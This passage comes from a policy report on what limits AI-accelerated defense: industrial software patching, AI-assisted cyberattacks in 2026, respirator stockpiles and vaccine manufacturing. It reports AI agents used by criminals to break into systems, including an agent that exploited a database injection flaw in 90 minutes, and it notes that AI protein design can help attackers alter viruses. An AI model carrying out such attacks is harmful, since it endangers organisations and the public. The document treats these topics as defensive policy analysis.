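Software is harder to patch in factories and power stations. Their control systems often run for 15 years or more, and operators may install changes only during planned shutdowns, which can be a year or more apart. Where a safety certificate covers one exact version of the software, an update can require recertifying the system. Kovacs also reports that Anthropic has recruited 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Claude should help them find flaws, but they will still have to wait for the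 next shutdown to install fixes.

Sometimes the company that made the software no longer exists. If the source code survives, an AI system could write a patch. Otherwise it would have to alter the compiled program directly. Many devices also accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. Some flaws can't be fixed by any software update, so the owner has to replace the equipment.

### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

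On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its announcement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which an AI model now carries out much of the attack. Developers originally made them so that security testers could attack clients' systems with permission. Criminals combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

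None of the weaknesses were new. The NCSC said that an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The frameworks are noisy on a network, so defenders can spot them fairly easily, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. After 90 minutes the agent had found and used a flaw that let it inject commands into a database, a kind of mistake that programmers have known how to avoid for more than twenty years.

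The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. That means installing updates, removing old accounts and keys, and checking every request for access, even from inside the network. Anthropic also advises defenders to add a second login step and keep detailed logs, which help even when a patch is late. But the NCSC can only count attacks that somebody notices, and noisy attacks on known weaknesses are the easiest to notice. Quieter attacks on unknown flaws may therefore be more common than its account suggests.

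Good patching practice may have to become much faster. Two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, although it contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, which few hospitals or factories can do now.

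### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders, at least for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out the reasoning. Automated systems do well when they can tell whether they have succeeded. Attackers get a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails, but defenders seldom do. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so somebody has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon borrows a maxim from software security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

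Defenders also have advantages. A software company can search its code for flaws before attackers see it, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Anthropic expects AI to eventually make important code far safer, and thinks the main danger is the period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the undergrowth.

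Joyce's comparison works only if flaws eventually run out. That is plausible for a program that changes little, but companies keep writing new code, and AI lets them write much more of it. Searching every version for flaws before release could limit new ones, though nobody yet has enough data to say whether it does.

The record so far fits both views. Attacks rose later than patches did. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Linux developers had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month and that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Defenders had a head start of several months, but only those who installed the patches benefited. A patch can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to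 see what changed and then attack machines still running the old one. AI makes this comparison quicker.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs by type of system. A browser maker that can find flaws, fix them and update its users' browsers within days seems to be gaining on attackers. A hospital that runs ten-year-old equipment is probably losing ground, because its maintenance schedule hasn't kept up with faster attackers.

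### What automatic updating could change

Phones and web browsers already update themselves, and the owner may only need to restart the device. If more software worked this way, the median delay could fall from weeks to days. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

One bad update can reach everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Attackers can also hijack the update system, as Russian intelligence did with the network software company SolarWinds in 2020.

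Software companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. With ten million customers, a company might update 100,000 machines on the first day, a million on the second and the rest on the third. A fault that shows up on the first day then affects 1% of customers, and nobody waits more than two days for the update. Keeping the old version on each machine, so that it can switch back by itself, also helps. The criteria in Chismon's framework for deciding what to automate include how reversible an action is, how far it reaches and how critical the system is. By those criteria, office laptops are good candidates for automation and a chemical plant's controllers are poor ones.

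A plant with two controllers for each job could update their software without stopping, since one could run the process while engineers updated the other. Many plants have only one per job, so patching faster would require the owner to buy a second, wait for delivery and install it during a shutdown.

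## Respirators and protective equipment

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes. It works on any airborne germ, including one that nobody has identified yet. Another copy of a software patch costs almost nothing, but every worker needs a separate respirator, and somebody has to make, store and deliver each one.

### How a respirator protects

A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in 1% of the particles. Particles get in through the filter and through gaps between the mask and the face, and more usually get in through the gaps. If the filter lets through 1% of particles and the gaps another 4%, the factor is 20. A perfect filter would raise it only to 25.

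A mask that also filters exhaled air protects other people. If an infected person and a colleague both wear such masks with a protection factor of 100, one particle in 100 gets out of the first mask and one in 100 of those gets into the second, so the colleague inhales a ten-thousandth of the dose they would inhale if neither wore a mask. Many reusable masks don't provide this combined protection because they have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered. Some newer models filter in both directions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

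An N95 is a disposable mask whose filter stops at least 95% of test particles. An elastomeric respirator is a rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. A powered air-purifying respirator (PAPR) uses a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air into a hood or face piece. The protection and cost figures below are estimates by the biosecurity team that Andrew Snyder-Beattie leads at Coefficient Giving.

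| Type | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 | None |
| N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 | A few shifts at most |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 | Six months before the filters need changing |
| PAPR | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 | Long-term, with charged batteries and new filters |

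The protection figures assume a good fit, and American workplace rules are more cautious. A half-mask, whether an N95 or an elastomeric mask, has to reach a factor of 100 in a measured fit test, but employers may assume a factor of only 10 in daily use. At that factor, two masks would reduce exposure a hundredfold instead of ten-thousandfold.

*The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus et al., 2024) reports on a meeting that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held with hospitals, manufacturers and officials. In one speaker's modeling, a well-fitted N95 protected workers well enough in most scenarios, except when they shared a room for long periods. Elastomeric masks did better because less air leaked around the sides. They also cost less in a pandemic, at $30 to $180 per person per year compared with $62.50 to $392.50 for N95s.

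An N95 typically has a shelf life of five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rubber part of an elastomeric mask often lasts ten years but its filters expire after five, so a stockpile would need new filters halfway through the masks' life. Snyder-Beattie gave a more optimistic figure of 20 years in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. Elastomeric masks take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space needed for an equivalent supply of N95s.

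### The four-pillar plan

In 2025, Snyder-Beattie's team proposed a defense against engineered pandemics. Its four pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out or kill them, early detection of new pathogens, and medical countermeasures. The team argues that no list of dangerous germs can be complete, because an attacker can always engineer one that isn't on it. But every germ has to get into a body to do harm, and one that spreads widely leaves detectable traces. The first three pillars use these facts to keep people alive and industry running while scientists develop vaccines and drugs. The team thinks these three pillars might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

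The respirator target is for most of the world's critical workers to be able to get an elastomeric mask with a fit factor (the protection factor measured in a fit test) above 100 within 24 hours. For the United States, the team proposes 30 million masks by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. They would go to people who have to leave home to run power plants, water systems, hospitals and other essential services while everyone else stays inside. The studies the team relies on put that group at between 12 million and 45 million people.

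The budget allows just under $17 per mask, but the Federation gives a typical price of $20 to $40. At that price, 30 million masks would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that the price might fall to $10 or even $5, cutting the total to $300 million or $150 million, within reach of a group of philanthropists. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5. A government could easily afford the higher price, so the uncertainty matters mostly if private donors have to pay.

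The number of masks needed is less certain than their price. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific recommended 58 million elastomeric masks, including spares, to protect the essential workforce for 150 days. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which certifies American respirators, estimated that 85 million essential workers outside healthcare could need N95s, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. Thirty million masks would cover about a third of those workers. The estimates differ mainly because people disagree about who is essential. In a pandemic deadly enough to keep most people at home, far fewer workers would probably count as essential than during COVID-19.

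Some workers can't wear a half-mask because of a beard, religious headwear or a medical device, so Gryphon Scientific recommended that 10% of a stockpile be powered air-purifying respirators (PAPRs). In a stockpile of 30 million, that would be three million PAPRs. They would cost at least $1.8 billion at current prices, more than three times the plan's whole American budget.

### What is in storage

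At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's reserve of medical supplies, held about 13 million N95s (Fortune, 2020). If 50 million essential workers had each used one a day, the masks would have run out in about six hours. The government then spent $6.1 billion in relief money on supplies for the stockpile, mostly ventilators and protective equipment, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. By 2022 the stockpile held about 540 million N95s, enough to last the same workers almost 11 days at the same rate.

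The 2022 reserve of 540 million N95s would last 85 million workers just over six days at one each per day, or six weeks at one each per week. Giving 50 million people a fresh N95 every day for 150 days would take 7.5 billion, about 14 times that reserve.

That count is now four years old, and N95s bought in 2020 and 2021 have reached or are reaching the end of their five-year shelf life. Walker and colleagues note that the reserve has no specific mandate to hold protective equipment, and that the emergency money that paid for it has run out. Unless managers have found other money to replace old stock, 11 days is probably an overestimate of the supply of unexpired masks. But in February 2020, federal health officials judged that several models should still protect people past their shelf life.

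Federal policy has since moved responsibility to the states. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) runs the federal reserve. In September 2026, its *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) described state and local stockpiles as the first source of commercially available products, with the federal reserve concentrating on specialized medicines. ASPR offers advice and some surplus supplies, but states get no dedicated federal money for stockpiles. Many states were already discarding masks from 2020 when the Federation wrote its memo. The national total is hard to establish because federal preparedness programs don't adequately track whether states can respond to an emergency, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026).

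Reusable masks have many advocates but few large buyers. Walker and colleagues recommended that the government start with 200,000 for hospital workers, at a cost of about $10 million. The charity Founders Pledge recommended a $539,800 grant to help the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security press for reusable masks in the federal stockpile. The center was still making that case in 2025, in *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies*.

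The main private effort is ProEquip, which Coefficient Giving funds to stockpile masks for American critical workers and plan their distribution. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, lists ProEquip as a grantee but doesn't give the number of masks ProEquip has bought. Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $100 million on biosecurity this year, but the whole sum wouldn't buy 30 million masks at today's prices. It also invited proposals to lobby governments to buy elastomeric masks, which suggests that governments had not yet bought them on the scale of the plan.

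Persuading a government to stockpile masks may take longer than making them. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two-to-three-year campaign to get one country to commit to a six-month stockpile. A campaign that began now would end in late 2028 at the earliest, a year after the plan's target date.

### The 2020 shortage and the idle factories

Demand for protective equipment rose to between 20 and 40 times its normal level in 2020, according to a paper by the manufacturer 3M for the China Development Research Foundation. No industry keeps that much spare capacity. At a National Academies workshop, 3M's Nicole McCullough said that many hospitals and companies had no stockpile, and that some masks in the federal reserve were past their shelf life.

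China expanded mask production fastest. At the end of February 2020, officials reported a daily output of about 116 million masks, 12 times the figure at the start of the month. But many factories had been closed then for the New Year holiday, and the increase over normal capacity of about 20 million a day was only about sixfold. Fewer than two million of the 116 million were N95-type masks, which need better filter fabric. China also had the unusual advantage of already making about half the world's masks, with suppliers of machines and fabric close by.

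In the United States, 3M raised its N95 output from about 22 million a month before the pandemic to about 95 million by the end of 2020. It could start quickly partly because it had kept idle machines for emergencies since the 2003 SARS outbreak. Its factories ran around the clock, and raw materials and hiring then limited further growth. Government money also helped, with one award paying for an increase of 26 million masks a month, according to ASPR's *IBx Portfolio*. If 50 million workers each used one mask a day, those 26 million would last about half a day, and even 95 million a month would cover only 6% of their needs. In June 2020, 3M's chief executive still expected demand to outpace supply for a while (Vander Wier, 2020, *Manufacturers adjust to increased need for PPE during COVID-19*).

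New designs also arrived quickly, but in small numbers. By July, Ford had developed and assembled PAPRs with advice from 3M, which had donated 6,000 of them to health workers, according to Direct Relief's *Thousands of Advanced Respirators Reach Health Workers* (2020).

After the emergency, hospitals went back to cheaper imports and many new American lines lost their customers. Honeywell opened N95 lines in Rhode Island and Arizona in 2020 and was laying off their workers by 2021. In August 2024, BARDA, the federal agency that funds medical countermeasures, tried to save some of the remaining capacity with a request for proposals titled *Sustainment of N95 Respirator Manufacturing Capacity*. It offered to pay manufacturers for three years to keep their lines running at no more than 10% of full capacity. For up to five and a half years afterward, and no later than September 2029, manufacturers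 would have to maintain the lines at their own expense and could not close or sell them without permission.

A production line running at 10% of capacity can increase output tenfold once it has enough workers and fabric, without waiting for new tooling. But the subsidy lasts only while politicians remember the last shortage. According to the Federation, Congress has already rescinded payments of this kind, and the 2024 request allowed the government to make no award.

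### Which steps AI labor can shorten

The filter is usually the slowest part of an N95 to make. A machine melts polypropylene, forces it through rows of tiny holes, and uses hot air to blow it into very fine fibers. An electric charge helps the fibers catch particles that would otherwise slip between them. In 2020, a German maker of these machines needed at least five to six months to build one. AI labor could help operators tune a new line until its fabric passed inspection, and might find substitute materials, but the machine builder would still have to cut and assemble the parts. Reusable masks reduce the problem, because a worker needs one set of filters for six months instead of roughly 180 N95s.

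The rubber face pieces need metal molds. AI systems could design a mold in hours, but a workshop may need weeks or months to cut, test and correct it. A mold that makes four face pieces every two minutes, almost without a break, produces about a million a year, so 30 molds could make the plan's 30 million in a year. If the molds took three months to make and the masks had to be ready by the end of 2027, about 35 molds would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, and the masks would also need straps, filters and packaging. But the target still looks physically possible if somebody places the order this winter, because manufacturers can add molds and presses in parallel.

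Every new model then needs certification. For an N95, a laboratory measures how much of a salt aerosol gets through the filter and how hard it is to breathe in and out. AI labor can prepare the application and help reviewers read it, but the laboratory still needs samples and working equipment. In March 2020 regulators allowed hospitals to use imported masks that NIOSH had not certified. NIOSH then tested the imports, and regulators used the results to revise their list of permitted masks. Skipping certification can save time, but then testing happens after the masks have reached workers.

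Fit testing is slow because each worker needs a separate test. Before a worker uses a mask, American employers normally have to give a medical evaluation and check that the mask seals. If a test takes 20 minutes, testing 30 million workers would take ten million hours, or about 125 working days for ten thousand testers. AI labor can schedule the appointments and teach people to put on their masks, but it can't measure leakage without a sensor. One healthcare expert at the Johns Hopkins meeting thought that measuring fit while the worker uses the mask would be a breakthrough, because it could remove the need for an appointment.

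The rules could change much faster. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026) describes a federal proposal to drop the medical evaluation for N95s and loose-fitting PAPRs. The proposal does not cover elastomeric half-masks, which the four-pillar plan depends on. Regulators have relaxed the rules in past pandemics, and the Federation wants them to announce in advance when they would do so in another emergency. Such an announcement would cost almost nothing and need no new technology.

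### Wearing, delivering and storing the masks

The plan assumes that people will wear their masks properly. The team argues, plausibly, that workers will be motivated enough if infection means almost certain death. But workers still have to eat. If two colleagues with a combined protection factor of 10,000 take off their masks to eat lunch together for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, they are unprotected for 5% of it, and their protection factor over the whole shift falls to about 20. Separate places to eat might therefore do more good than a better mask. Motivation would also be weaker against a disease with a lower death rate, or one that spread for months before anyone became seriously ill.

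Comfort is a smaller problem than people often assume. Elastomeric masks muffle speech and collect moisture, but Walker and colleagues report that respondents to a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers preferred them to N95s in high-risk situations. About half of the workers in a larger 2021 survey preferred elastomeric masks or PAPRs. Much of this evidence comes from hospitals that had already adopted reusable masks and trained their staff, so a power plant whose workers first used them in an emergency would probably have more trouble.

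Meeting the 24-hour target depends mostly on where the masks are stored. Snyder-Beattie imagines essential workers waking up to find one on the doorstep. Delivering 30 million in a day would use roughly half of the country's normal parcel capacity, and a federal pandemic plan projects that as many as 40% of workers could be absent. Delivery drivers would need their masks first. States and tribes also faced delays in recent emergencies because they didn't know how to request supplies from the federal reserve or whom to ask, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*. The Federation proposes keeping the masks at workplaces, where each takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug. Workers could then collect one at the start of a shift, which would make the 24-hour target fairly easy to meet.

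Thousands of small stores are harder to inspect than one warehouse, however, and even central stores can deteriorate. In 2014 auditors found that the Department of Homeland Security had 16 million surgical masks but little idea of how many it needed, and that some of its hand sanitizer had expired more than four years earlier (*Homeland Security's pandemic stockpile a mess*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2014). In November 2026 NIOSH published advice on testing stored N95s (summarized in *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). NIOSH suggests that managers without a sampling expert send 40 randomly chosen masks from each production lot to a laboratory. If 5% of a lot were faulty, a sample of 40 would include at least one bad mask 87% of the time. If 1% were faulty, the chance would be only about a third. Sampling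 can therefore reveal a widespread fault, but it can't guarantee that every mask works.

Replacing stockpiled masks regularly would help keep the stock from expiring and give factories steady orders that keep them in business. A stockpile of 30 million masks with a ten-year life needs three million new ones a year. But filling the stockpile at that rate would take ten years. Buying most of the masks at once and replacing them gradually would protect people sooner, although some would then stay in storage past their expiry date. Hospitals can use up older N95s in daily work before they expire, but few workplaces use elastomeric masks every day.

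The plan is weakest if the germ lives in soil, dust or water as well as in people. The team's main example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognize them. If two people each wear a mask that cuts exposure by a factor of 100, the combined reduction is a factor of 10,000, but a worker breathing in germs from the environment would get only the factor of 100. The team is less confident that this would be enough. Some elastomeric masks exceed a factor of 1,000 and some military gas masks exceed 10,000, but they would probably cost more. Workers would also need clean air whenever they took their masks off to eat or sleep, and in this scenario ordinary houses might not provide it.

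## Vaccine manufacturing capacity

Unlike a respirator, a vaccine keeps protecting people while they eat, sleep and see their families, but developers cannot start making one until someone has detected the disease and sequenced the pathogen. They then have to test it on people, produce at least one dose for everyone who needs it, and deliver the doses. Under the four-pillar plan, respirators protect essential workers in the meantime.

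### From sequence to injection

The quickest vaccines to design so far use messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries genetic instructions to a cell's protein-building machinery. The maker writes mRNA instructions for one piece of a virus and wraps the mRNA in tiny droplets of fat. The recipient's cells build the piece, and the immune system learns to recognize it. For another virus, the maker changes the instructions and keeps most of the equipment. Developers call a reusable method like this a platform.

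Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine on December 18. The manufacturing figures in the lower half of the table are rough, and much of the manufacturing work overlapped with the trials.

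| Step | Duration | What AI labor could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the sequence | 2 days | Nearly all of it |
| Animal tests, and making doses for the first trial | 63 days | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials, for safety and dose | 133 days | Paperwork, recruitment, analysis |
| Phase 3 trial, for protection against disease | 126 days | Paperwork, recruitment, analysis |
| FDA review | 18 days | Most of it |
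| Setting up large-scale production | Several months | Process design, troubleshooting |
| Making a batch of the active ingredient | About 4 weeks | Some testing and scheduling |
| Filling vials | 1–2 weeks | Scheduling |
| Testing and releasing the batch | At least 2 weeks | Reading the results |
| Distribution | Days to more than a year | Planning |

The steps from design to FDA review of Moderna's vaccine add up to 342 days. If AI had done the design and the review instantly, the total would still have been 322 days, a speedup of 1.06 times. But design can take far longer for an unfamiliar virus. Moderna needed only two days because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. AI could save much more time on a problem like finding an HIV vaccine, which researchers have been working on since the 1980s.

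The length of a Phase 3 trial depends on how quickly people fall ill. Half the participants get the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers wait until there are enough cases to compare the groups. In the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine trial, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. A trial that needs 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo takes two months if 0.5% of them fall ill each month. If only 0.1% do, it takes ten months, or two months with five times as many participants. AI labor can help choose places where the disease is spreading, but the researchers still have to wait for infections.

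The FDA also wanted safety data covering a median of two months after the last dose. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, so half the participants had to be about three months past their first injection before the company could apply.

Manufacturing has similar waits. The standard sterility test takes 14 days because a laboratory has to see whether anything grows in the sample. Quicker tests exist, but a manufacturer has to show regulators that they are as reliable. Engineering can still shorten production. Pfizer's early batches of COVID-19 vaccine took about 110 days from the first step to a finished vial, and by February 2021 the company expected to reduce that to 60.

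Supplying the world with COVID-19 vaccines took much longer than authorizing them. At the end of 2021, a year after the first approvals, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Limited manufacturing capacity was only part of the reason. Rich countries had also bought most of the early supply, and some governments restricted exports.

### Operation Warp Speed

Drug companies normally prepare a factory for large-scale production only once a trial looks promising, because most products fail. In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to prepare factories while trials were still running. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer took no development money but had a $1.95 billion order for its first 100 million doses. The trials were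 as large as ordinary ones, so the program saved time mainly by accepting that some of the money would be wasted.

Suppose that each of six vaccines has a 30% chance of working and that preparing a factory for one costs $500 million. Preparing all six costs $3 billion and gives an 88% chance that at least one works. On average, 4.2 of the factories turn out useless, which wastes $2.1 billion. But the COVID-19 pandemic cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a briefing by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Avoiding even a thousandth of that loss would pay for the wasted factories six times over. The 88% assumes that the vaccines succeed or fail independently, which is less likely when they share a technology, so there was good reason to back three technologies.

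Funding did not remove every delay. GAO reported that the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw expansion work at vaccine plants, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians to install equipment, and the program asked for 16 military staff to help with quality control. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March.

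The worst failure happened at an Emergent BioSolutions plant in Baltimore that the government had chosen in 2012 as a standby site for emergencies. In 2020 the government gave the company a $628 million order, mostly to reserve space there. The plant made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, ruining about 15 million doses, and production stopped for months. Congressional investigators later estimated that nearly 400 million doses were lost in total and blamed inexperienced staff and high turnover, among other things. AI systems could monitor a plant's data for early signs of contamination, but they couldn't replace a workforce that had made vaccines every week for years. Americans still had enough vaccine because the Pfizer and Moderna factories worked.

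### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, CEPI set the 100 Days Mission. Its goal is that once scientists identify a germ that could cause a pandemic, the world could have a vaccine that works, is safe and is widely available in as few as 100 days. CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, named three requirements in an interview with Kelland (*Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*): technology ready for each dangerous group of viruses, manufacturing and regulatory plans agreed in advance, and teams ready to respond to an outbreak. In practice, this means having partly developed vaccines for related viruses, trial sites with trained staff, and factories that can switch products.

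Moderna's Phase 3 trial alone took 126 days, so the goal is realistic only if regulators allow emergency use before a full efficacy trial. They would have to rely on safety data and the immune response, which they can interpret only if they know roughly what level of antibodies protects people. Evidence from vaccines for related viruses can help them estimate that level, which is why CEPI works on whole viral families.

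The goal had its first big test in 2026. On May 17, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency. Bundibugyo is a rare relative of the better-known Zaire species of Ebola virus, and no approved vaccine targeted it.

| Days after the emergency declaration | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | CEPI has activated six standing networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial experts |
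| 14 | CEPI has funded three vaccine projects |
| About 68 | First person receives Oxford University's vaccine in a Phase 1 trial |
| 79 | First person receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 100 | Both are in Phase 1; a third candidate still needs a manufacturing process |
| 197 | Oxford's vaccine enters an efficacy trial |
| 229 or later | First efficacy results, in early 2027 |

Making trial doses was one of the quickest steps. The Serum Institute of India, which manufactures Oxford's vaccine, produced enough active ingredient for the first trials in 14 days (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, 2026). The company already belonged to CEPI's manufacturing network (University of Oxford, *Oxford Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate receives CEPI backing*, 2026) and had used the same platform before. Prior experience with the process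 can evidently save months.

The 2026 effort took about 129 days to get from the first injection to the efficacy trial, almost the same as the 133 days between Moderna's first COVID-19 injection and its Phase 3 trial. The time from the start of the emergency to the first injection was also about the same as the 65 days Moderna took from the published sequence. AI systems had improved enormously in the six years between the two efforts. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2020 effort had far more money and the 2026 one took place in a region with more than 100 armed groups, but it doesn't suggest that design held either project back.

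CEPI found many other delays. Its partners had laboratory tests and blood samples from Ebola survivors, but nobody had negotiated the agreements needed to move the samples across borders. Access to suitable test animals was limited at first, and scientists still couldn't measure an immune response quickly. AI labor could have drafted the agreements before the outbreak, and governments could have signed them, which would have removed some delay without any new factory.

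The response was still much faster than earlier ones. The WHO had estimated that vaccines might need six to nine months to be ready for trials, but they took less than three, according to Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*. In the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, more than twice as much time passed between the first reported case and the first trial injection. But by November 30, 2026, nearly 6,000 people had died in the Congo, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

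Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against the Zaire species, was the first to enter the efficacy trial, in October, more than a month before Oxford's vaccine. The *100 Days Mission clock* (2026), a tracker by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), records that a WHO advisory group recommended Ervebo in July, after new data suggested that it might also protect against Bundibugyo, and that an international stockpile released 70,000 doses. Nobody yet knows whether it works against Bundibugyo, but the trial could start without waiting for doses to be manufactured.

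### How long trials take for a drug found with AI

AI has already shortened the early part of drug development. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company's quickest projects took 9 to 18 months to find a candidate. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

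The drug has moved slowly through clinical trials. Phase 2 trials began in April 2023 (GEN, *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II*) and measured the drug's effects after 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 patient 41 months later, on September 9, 2026. The Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and its lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well. By then, more than six years will have passed since the start of Phase 2, while finding the candidate instantly would have saved at most 18 months.

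Treatment took up only a small part of those 41 months. The company also had to recruit patients, analyze the results, agree on a design for the next trial and pay for it. AI labor could speed up some of that work. An emergency vaccine trial would move faster still, because governments would pay to overlap the steps and infections can appear within weeks, whereas lung scarring takes months to measure. Rentosertib is therefore a poor guide to how long a pandemic vaccine would take, but it does show how little development time may be left for better drug design to save.

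### Whether AI-designed countermeasures can outpace threats

Some people think the best defense against AI-enabled biological weapons is developing cures faster. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, argue that developers can't reliably screen the output of AI models that design proteins, because a dangerous protein looks much like a harmless one until somebody tests it. They want the United States to be able to design a countermeasure in days, make it in weeks and distribute it before an outbreak becomes a crisis. Jason Kaelber, who researches AI-assisted bioengineering, writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that about one in a thousand designed proteins worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now make real progress. He expects AI biology tools to deliver cures before harms.

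Better success rates also help attackers, as Kaelber accepts, because they reduce the number of people and experiments needed to alter a virus. The Feldmans think attackers have the easier task. A countermeasure has to bind to its target, be safe for the patient and be manufacturable in bulk, and most AI designs fail at least one of these tests. The data needed to train a model to avoid these failures are often private or don't exist.

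The Feldmans think design must be backed by a network of standby factories with supplies in stock, a faster path through regulation and regular exercises. They say the country had no standing federal capacity to make large amounts of AI-designed antibodies. Their proposals are close to CEPI's, so the disagreement is mostly about what to pay for first. Factories and trial networks have the stronger claim, because existing factories can be used to make new designs, and a design helps nobody until it can be made. Design could come first for a virus so unusual that no known approach works.

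The antibody drugs that the Feldmans emphasize suit AI design well, but they require far more material per person than vaccines. One COVID-19 antibody treatment, sotrovimab, used 500 milligrams per patient, 5,000 times the 100 micrograms of mRNA in a Moderna dose. Manufacturers produce antibodies in living cells grown in large tanks, so treating millions of people would require many tanks, and the cells' growth rate limits how quickly each tank can produce the drug.

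Designing a vaccine to work at a lower dose can also let a factory make more doses. Pfizer's vaccine used 30 micrograms of mRNA per dose, so the same amount of mRNA made more than three times as many doses as Moderna's did. In 2023 Japan approved a vaccine whose RNA makes copies of itself in the body, which brought the dose down to 5 micrograms. If AI systems find designs that work at a twentieth of the dose, the existing tanks and reactors can supply twenty times as many people, but the number of vials to fill per person would stay the same.

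If infections double each week early in an epidemic, starting vaccination two days earlier means that about 18% fewer people have been infected by then, and starting 18 days earlier means about one-sixth as many have. An AI system that let regulators finish an 18-day review in an afternoon could do a lot of good, even though it would shorten Moderna's timeline by only 5%. But removing a month of waiting for equipment would do more, and a government can remove that wait years before an outbreak.

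### Capacity and policy in 2025 and 2026

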